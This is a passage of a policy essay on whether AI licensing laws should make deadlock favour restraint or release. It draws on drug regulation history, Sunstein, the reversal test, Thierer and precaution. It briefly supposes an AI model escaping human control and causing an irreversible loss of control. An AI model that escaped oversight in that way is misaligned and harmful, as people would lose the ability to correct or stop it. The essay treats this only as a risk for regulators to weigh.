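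Developers' ability to look for another site reduces the effect of local opposition but does not remove it. The search takes time and money, and a company that needs a very large amount of power may have only a few choices. Opposition in one county can also encourage opposition in the next. A statewide moratorium or a shortage of grid connections would affect many sites at once, so it would slow scaling more than unrelated refusals at the same number of sites.

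Sometimes people disagree about whether a permit is needed. Elon Musk's company xAI ran gas turbines at its Memphis data center before it had an air permit for them, arguing that temporary turbines were exempt. Opponents disputed this, but the turbines ran during the dispute. The county health department granted a permit for 15 of them in July 2025. xAI could run the turbines in the meantime because it could act on its own reading of the rule until somebody stopped it.

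### Requiring approval before release

Congress could reverse the default for AI models by requiring developers to get permission before releasing advanced ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced in December 2026, would do this. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe the bill as a full licensing regime and consider it, in effect, a formal version of the Trump administration's current practice.

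Other proposals also involve government evaluation but differ in what happens if the government fails to decide. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three members of the House, would let the secretary of commerce block an unacceptably dangerous model. OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026 would require an evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, before release. But as Khan explains, CAISI could not block the model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

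Disclosure rules do even less to change the default. The July version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would have required developers to publish a report on a model's capabilities and risks "before or when" releasing it, according to her office's *Frontier Act section by section* (2026). A developer could have met that duty without anyone's agreement. The revised bill would also give the government power to block dangerous models.

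| Proposal | Power over a release | If officials reach no decision |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Officials must approve it | The developer waits |
| SAFE AI Act | Officials can block it | The developer may release a model that meets the safety standards |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Officials evaluate the model but cannot block it | The developer may release the model after the deadline |
| FRONTIER Act's disclosure duty | The developer publishes a report | The developer may release the model |

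A single agency can operate under both kinds of default, so its failure to decide can hurt some applicants and help others. New interstate gas pipelines in the United States need approval from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. From February to August 2017, the commission had too few members to vote formally, so it could not approve any major ones. In September 2021, its members split two to two over new market rules proposed by PJM, a large grid operator. The rules took effect automatically, because the law lets such a proposal go ahead unless the commission acts in time.

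The MONITOR Act would first have to get through Congress, where deadlock still favours developers. If it passed, deadlock would favour restraint at two levels. If officials could not agree on an application, the model would stay off the market, and legislators who wanted to abolish licensing would need the consent of every veto player. A campaigner for restraint might therefore want fewer vetoes before the bill passes and more afterwards, while a developer would want the opposite.

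### Who gains when the approvers disagree

People who want fewer powerful models on the market would gain most directly from deadlock inside a licensing regime, but companies with approved models would gain too. Suppose one developer gets a licence in March and its rival's application then stalls for a year. The first developer can sell its model without competition from the second, so it has a reason to encourage officials to examine the rival's application closely and may come to favor delay.

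Foreign companies could gain customers abroad, where American officials have no power to license their models. They might also attract some American users, depending on whether the law covers imported services and downloadable models.

The developer with the stalled application might not have to stop scaling, because a rule that covers only release still allows training and internal use. It could use the unreleased model to write code and run experiments, and so train a better one. Deadlock would then keep the set of publicly available models unchanged while the most capable models continued to improve in private, where the public might learn less about them.

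Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test models before internal as well as external deployment, and CAISI could require companies to keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow. Amodei's proposed waiting period is also aimed at internal use. But CAISI would have to decide to impose the growth limits, and if officials disagreed about doing so, companies could carry on without them. For disagreement to favour restraint, the law would have to forbid fully automated AI research until officials approved it.

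Some rules make deployment depend on the developer's cooperation rather than an official's approval. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* covers a 2025 bill that would have banned deployment unless the developer complied with a federal evaluation programme, and would have imposed fines of at least $1 million a day for violations. Disagreement among officials about the results would not stop a developer that had met the programme's requirements.

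### Captured and hurried approvers

A licensing rule does little to restrain developers if the approver nearly always says yes. Officials may lean toward approval because developers know more about their models and can offer officials well-paid jobs. Khan warns that a body that keeps updating its own standards remains open to influence from the most technically capable party before it. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would develop some of its methods with the companies it evaluates.

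The objection holds for a single approver. If the industry gains control of an agency that would have approved 80 percent of applications, and the agency then approves all of them, the default no longer constrains developers. The same could happen without corruption if a president who favours rapid scaling appoints the person who signs the licences.

Dividing the power to block gives some protection against capture. If five independent bodies must all consent, capturing one raises the chance of approval only from 33 to 41 percent, because the developer still has to win over the other four. But the five bodies would also reject many safe models, for the reason Bostrom and colleagues give.

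Dividing the power to approve favours developers when they need only one approval. The MONITOR and FRONTIER bills both rely on independent verification organisations to test models. Suppose a developer could approach five of them and needed a favourable report from only one. If each independently had a 10 percent chance of passing a dangerous model, the chance that at least one would pass it would be 41 percent, and a developer that captured a single organisation would be certain of a favourable report. Congress could prevent this by having the government assign the tester, or by making the developer disclose every unfavourable report.

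A deadline can change what happens when a regulator doesn't act. Under American drug law from 1938, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration objected or extended the review. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the medical officer in charge, repeatedly found the application incomplete, which stopped the drug from going on sale automatically. By the time the company withdrew its application in 1962, doctors had linked thalidomide to severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad.

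Kelsey's persistence shows that a good official can hold back a drug even when the default favours release. But Congress did not want to depend on such officials, and in 1962 it required the agency to approve each new drug before a company could sell it. From then on, an overworked reviewer who did nothing would delay a drug instead of releasing it.

The new default did not remove time pressure. From 1992 the agency had target dates for its decisions, though missing one did not make a drug legal to sell. Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that drugs approved just before those dates were more likely to have serious safety problems later. Reviewers could have missed the deadline and kept the drugs off the market, but some apparently approved them too soon. The MONITOR Act's proposed regulator could face the same temptation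 if Congress gave it a target date and too few staff to check the independent testers' findings properly.

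## Whether the status quo deserves the benefit of the doubt

When Congress rewrote the drug law in 1962, it changed what happened if officials did nothing. It also began requiring companies to prove that new drugs worked. Describing what happens when nobody reaches a decision does not settle the normative question of who should have to justify themselves.

In criminal trials, the status quo doesn't determine who has the burden of proof. A court may hold a defendant in jail until the trial or grant bail, but the prosecutor has to prove guilt either way. If the burden depended on the status quo, defendants in jail would have to prove their innocence and those on bail would not.

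In legislatures, supporters of a new law have to win votes, while its opponents can simply wait. This makes it easier to confuse whether supporters carry a burden in practice with whether they ought to, but having to win votes doesn't show that they ought to carry one.

### Placing the burden of proof

A developer can present a licensing law as a departure from the freedom companies have now. A campaigner for restraint can present the developer's next model as the departure, because nobody has lived with a system that capable. Both the law and the model would be new, but the campaigner's argument takes today's capability as the baseline. If the baseline is continued growth in capability, slowing down is the departure, and developers get the benefit of the doubt again.

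A Hawaii bill quoted in Reason's *AI Regulators Are More Likely To Run Amok Than Is AI* would have explicitly shifted the burden of proof to anyone who wants to innovate. OpenAI now accepts something similar for the most capable systems. Its leaders want developers to have safeguards in place before each step up in capability, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

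The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose tests suggest a 70 percent chance that a model is safe to release, and whoever bears the burden must show a 90 percent chance that they are right. If the developer has to prove that the model is safe, it stays off the market. If the government has to prove that it is dangerous, the developer may release it, because officials can show only a 30 percent chance of danger. The outcome depends only on who bears the burden whenever the chance of safety is between 10 and 90 percent.

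### Sunstein and the bakers' hours

People often defend leaving the law alone as neutral. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein attacked this idea in his 1987 article *Lochner's Legacy*. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the Supreme Court struck down limits of 10 hours a day and 60 hours a week for bakery employees. Reason's *Lochner and Liberty* explains that the Court divided five to four and relied on the liberty of contract.

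Sunstein argued that the judges had treated as natural the bargains made under the common law, the rules that courts had built up on property and contracts. A law that changed those bargains therefore looked like interference, and leaving them alone looked like doing nothing. But the common law was also the government's work. It let the owner keep workers out of the bakery and decided which promises the courts would enforce, so it affected what hours a baker could refuse.

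In 1937 the US Supreme Court upheld a minimum wage for women in *West Coast Hotel v. Parrish*, reasoning that without one, the public would in effect subsidise employers who paid less than a living wage. On this view, having no minimum wage is also a policy.

Bernstein (2003), in *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy*, disputes Sunstein's history. The Court of that period let states replace some common-law rules, as when it upheld New York's compensation scheme for injured workers in 1917. Sunstein later acknowledged that his article was not a work of legal history. But his point about baselines doesn't depend on what the judges of 1905 believed.

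The freedom to train a frontier model depends partly on laws that the government makes and enforces. Property law lets a company keep others from using its chips and models. Limited liability means that shareholders can lose no more than they invested, even if a model causes much greater damage. Supporters of light regulation sometimes make the same point with pride. The Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, attributes rapid innovation on the internet to "a deliberate set of policy choices."

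Competition law may also affect the speed of AI progress. In September 2026 David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down, but rejected their request for an antitrust waiver, which he said would let them "form a cartel" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). A company that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals, but agreeing with them to slow down may lead to a lawsuit. Courts might well tolerate a genuine safety agreement, but while companies are unsure of that, the law discourages them from making one.

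By Sunstein's argument, neither the developers nor their opponents can claim neutrality, since the status quo and a licensing regime are both choices. But a developer can defend the freedom to build without appealing to the status quo, by arguing that people should be free to act unless there is a good reason to stop them. This presumption in favour of liberty would be a reason to change the law in Europe, where farmers need authorisation to plant a genetically modified crop.

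### The reversal test and the speed of AI

People also tend to prefer an option just because they already have it. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, describe a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Each group chose among six combinations of reliability and price. About 60 percent of those with reliable service chose to keep it, and about 58 percent of the others chose to keep their cheaper, less reliable service. In each group, fewer than 6 percent chose the service the other group had.

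Bostrom and Ord proposed a test for status quo bias. When someone thinks that increasing some quantity would make things worse, the test is to ask whether decreasing it would make things better. Someone who thinks both changes would be bad has to explain why the present amount can't be improved on. If they have no good explanation, it is reasonable to suspect bias. The test works because most quantities can take many values, and only a few of these are local optima, where a small change in either direction makes things worse. It would be a coincidence if the present value were one of them.

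A legislator who opposes a waiting period between AI models, but would also oppose a subsidy to speed up AI progress, has to explain why the present speed is near the best. The legislator might answer that slower progress would delay new medicines and help China catch up, while faster progress would leave too little time for safety research. These are good reasons to think that a best speed exists somewhere in between, but they don't show that the industry has found it. The present speed results from the supply of chips, the mood of investors and competition between companies, and nobody set it by weighing benefits against risks.

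The pace of AI progress has also changed. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer. Someone who thought the pace was about right in January and still thinks so in December needs to explain why the right pace increased too. More capable models may have sped up safety research, but that would need evidence.

People with more extreme views pass the test easily. Häggström wants AI development to stop, and an enthusiast may want it to go as fast as possible, so neither thinks the present speed is best. Amodei doesn't either, since he wants development to slow down, but he considers a pause undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. That explains why he doesn't want to stop, but not why a wait of 60 to 90 days is better than one of 30 or 200.

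The reversal test is harder to pass for a campaigner who wants to cap AI at today's capability. Unless the campaigner thinks it would be better to withdraw every model released since 2024, they have to explain why the right level is the one AI happened to reach in December 2026. They could answer that businesses and hospitals already rely on existing models, which Bostrom and Ord would count as a transition cost. A better answer is that people have some experience of what today's models do, whereas a more capable model could bring large and unfamiliar losses. Bostrom and Ord accept an argument from risk if the expected losses outweigh the expected gains. But if the reason for the cap is ignorance, the cap should rise as researchers learn more.

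Bostrom and Ord also devised a "double reversal test", which uses two meanings of "status quo": the current value of a quantity, and whatever follows if nobody intervenes. In their example, a poison in the water supply threatens to lower everyone's intelligence, and a safe gene therapy can permanently offset the damage. Most people would use the therapy to keep intelligence where it is. Years later the poison disappears, so intelligence will rise if nobody acts. Hardly anyone would add new poison to prevent the rise, which suggests that the therapy would have been a good idea even without the original poison.

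A similar test for AI might begin with a new training method that doubles the speed of progress. A legislator who liked the old speed votes for a waiting period that restores it. Later the new method stops helping, and the waiting period now makes progress slower than it was at the start. If the legislator would keep the waiting period anyway, there is a strong case for having adopted it before the new method appeared. If the legislator would repeal it, the test gives no reason to change the original speed.

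The first part of this story resembles the situation in 2026. A legislator who gives the status quo the benefit of the doubt now has a reason to slow AI down if she means the pace of 2025, but a reason to do nothing if she means whatever happens without a new law.

Bostrom and Ord note that the test is less conclusive for very large changes, so it is of little help in judging a complete halt. It also compares only outcomes, and someone who would welcome slower progress may still object to giving the government control over it.

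### Permissionless innovation

The best-known objection of this kind comes from the policy analyst Adam Thierer, who uses "permissionless innovation" to mean that people should generally be free to try new technologies without prior approval. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), he argues that officials should treat an innovation as innocent until proven guilty.

Thierer's main argument concerns knowledge. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner can collect all useful knowledge, because much of it is scattered among people who each know their own circumstances. Thierer makes the related point that engineers learn from failures, many of which nobody foresaw, so a rule written in advance may forbid harmless products and miss ones that turn out to be dangerous. If the law prevents people from experimenting, they also lose the improvements they would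 have discovered, and nobody can count those.

Mistaken rules can also last a long time. Thierer cites a 2017 Deloitte survey which found that the government had never updated 68 percent of federal regulations, though some may not have needed it. Suppose a new AI law has a 40 percent chance of doing 10 units of good a year and a 60 percent chance of doing 10 units of harm a year. If it stays in force for ten years whether or not it works, its expected value is −20 units. If legislators can repeal a harmful law after one year, the expected value is +34, because a good law still brings ten years of benefits while a bad one does only one year of harm.

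Veto players thus give legislators a reason to be careful about what they enact. But veto players can also prolong a mistaken decision to enact nothing, so the argument supports laws that are easy to revise more than it supports having no law. Thierer complains about "vetocracy", in which too many people can hold up a project. His complaint is about mandates and permits, so it gives him no reason to object to the vetoes that stop AI bills in Congress.

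Adam Thierer's favourite example of the harm done by excessive precaution is nuclear power. In R Street Institute's *Bottling Up Innovation, Adam Thierer’s Fight for Technological Freedom*, he says that such precaution has essentially regulated nuclear power out of existence. He exaggerates, since reactors still produce nearly a fifth of American electricity. But the United States almost stopped building new ones for decades and burned more coal and gas instead, and pollution from coal kills people every year.

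Thierer makes exceptions for the worst dangers, but he has stated the test for them in two ways, and the difference matters for frontier AI. In the 2022 essay, he says strict controls may be appropriate if a harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic *or* a direct threat to life. In the interview, he joins the first five conditions with "and". A model that escaped human control could cause irreversible and catastrophic harm, but nobody has shown that this is highly probable or immediate. Frontier AI could therefore qualify for strict controls now under the essay's test, but under the interview's test it would qualify only once the danger was close, which may be too late for Congress to act.

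### The capture objection

Sacks distrusts new rules for a different reason. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) report that he called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. He wrote that audits and embedded evaluators "are fixed costs that big labs can absorb", but that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

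The economics behind the objection is sound. A compliance cost of $20 million a year is 0.2 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion and 40 percent for one that takes in $50 million. The objection weakens if the law exempts small companies. With the $500 million revenue threshold in California's and New York's laws, the same cost would be at most 4 percent of a covered company's revenue. But exemptions have a drawback, because safety advocates, as VandeHei and Allen point out, also worry about smaller models, especially ones that people can download and alter.

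Capture is also an odd reason to have no regulation, because companies can lobby to keep a gap in the law as well as to fill one. Karpf wants regulation, but he thinks Amodei should not set the pace of AI, noting that Anthropic is winning the race. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, likewise thinks Trump is wrong to reject regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. The objection is therefore mainly about who writes the rules and whom they cover.

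Sacks would rely on product liability and market pressure instead of prior approval. Liability leaves companies free to experiment, and the threat of damages gives them a reason to be careful. From 9 December 2026, European Union rules extend strict product liability to standalone software, so a victim need not prove that the maker was careless. But a company can't pay more than it owns. If a model could cause damage many times greater than its developer's assets, the threat of a lawsuit would deter the developer too little, and money could not repair some of the harm.

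### Precaution and irreversible harm

The precautionary principle starts from that kind of harm. In 1998, academics and activists meeting at Wingspread, Wisconsin, called for precautions when an activity threatens health or the environment, even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect, and put the burden of proof on those who propose the activity. The 1992 Rio Declaration contains a weaker version, which says only that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.

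In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein also criticized the strong version of the precautionary principle, arguing that it forbids everything because regulation can cause harm too. If banning a new drug might lead to deaths, the principle forbids both the drug and the ban. He thought people miss this because they focus more on losses relative to the status quo than on gains they never receive. Rosner and Bakir, in *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies*, object that some policymakers dismiss precaution as Luddism, a blind hostility to machines. Sunstein's criticism is more serious than the charge of Luddism, and he still supported special precautions against catastrophes.

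The value of waiting for information before doing something irreversible can justify such precautions, even without a general burden of proof. Suppose a new model has a 90 percent chance of producing benefits worth 100 and a 10 percent chance of causing harm worth 500. Waiting a year would reduce the benefits to 90.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Release now, with no way to undo the harm | 40 |
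| Wait a year for tests that show whether the model is harmful | 81 |
| Wait a year for tests that show nothing, then release | 31 |
| Release now, but withdraw a harmful model after damage of 50 | 85 |

Waiting is best when the harm is irreversible and the tests are informative. If the developer can withdraw a harmful model in time, immediate release is slightly better, as Thierer would expect. If the tests reveal nothing, waiting only delays the benefits. Thierer's claim that only experience reveals certain problems is therefore a serious objection to long tests before release. A limited release to selected users can provide some of that experience at lower risk.

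Delay can cause irreversible losses too. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The example counts such losses as part of the harm from waiting, and informative tests would remain worthwhile unless that harm rose from 10 to more than about 55. Real estimates would be far less certain, especially for a disaster with no precedent. But a society could not reverse a permanent loss of control over its AI systems the way it can end a delay by approving a treatment the following year.

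### Which arguments depend on the definition

The warning about mistakes in new statutes and the conservative argument that people know how the existing rules work both depend on reading the status quo as the law in force. The conservative argument weakens as AI changes. Americans have decades of experience with product liability, but not with relying on it as the main safeguard against models that can do AI research.

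The trajectory reading doesn't allow the same appeal to experience, because nobody has experienced where scaling leads. But it does take into account the speed of progress, which the reversal test requires. Applying the strong precautionary principle also requires attention to capabilities. A legislator who looks only at statutes sees nothing new when a company releases a far more powerful model, and might even apply the principle against regulation, since a new law is also untested.

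Sunstein's argument applies on both readings of the status quo, because existing law shapes both the path of scaling and the permission to scale. The arguments from trial and error, capture and irreversibility also apply on both, because they don't depend on which arrangement came first. Who should bear the burden of justification under these arguments depends on the system. If a chatbot gives bad tax advice, users can notice and the company can fix it, so officials should have to justify requiring approval in advance. If a downloadable model might help someone create a pandemic virus, the developer should have to justify the release, because it could never recall the copies. A model that runs only on the company's own servers is an intermediate case. The company can switch it off, as Anthropic did in June, but can't undo what people have already done with its help.
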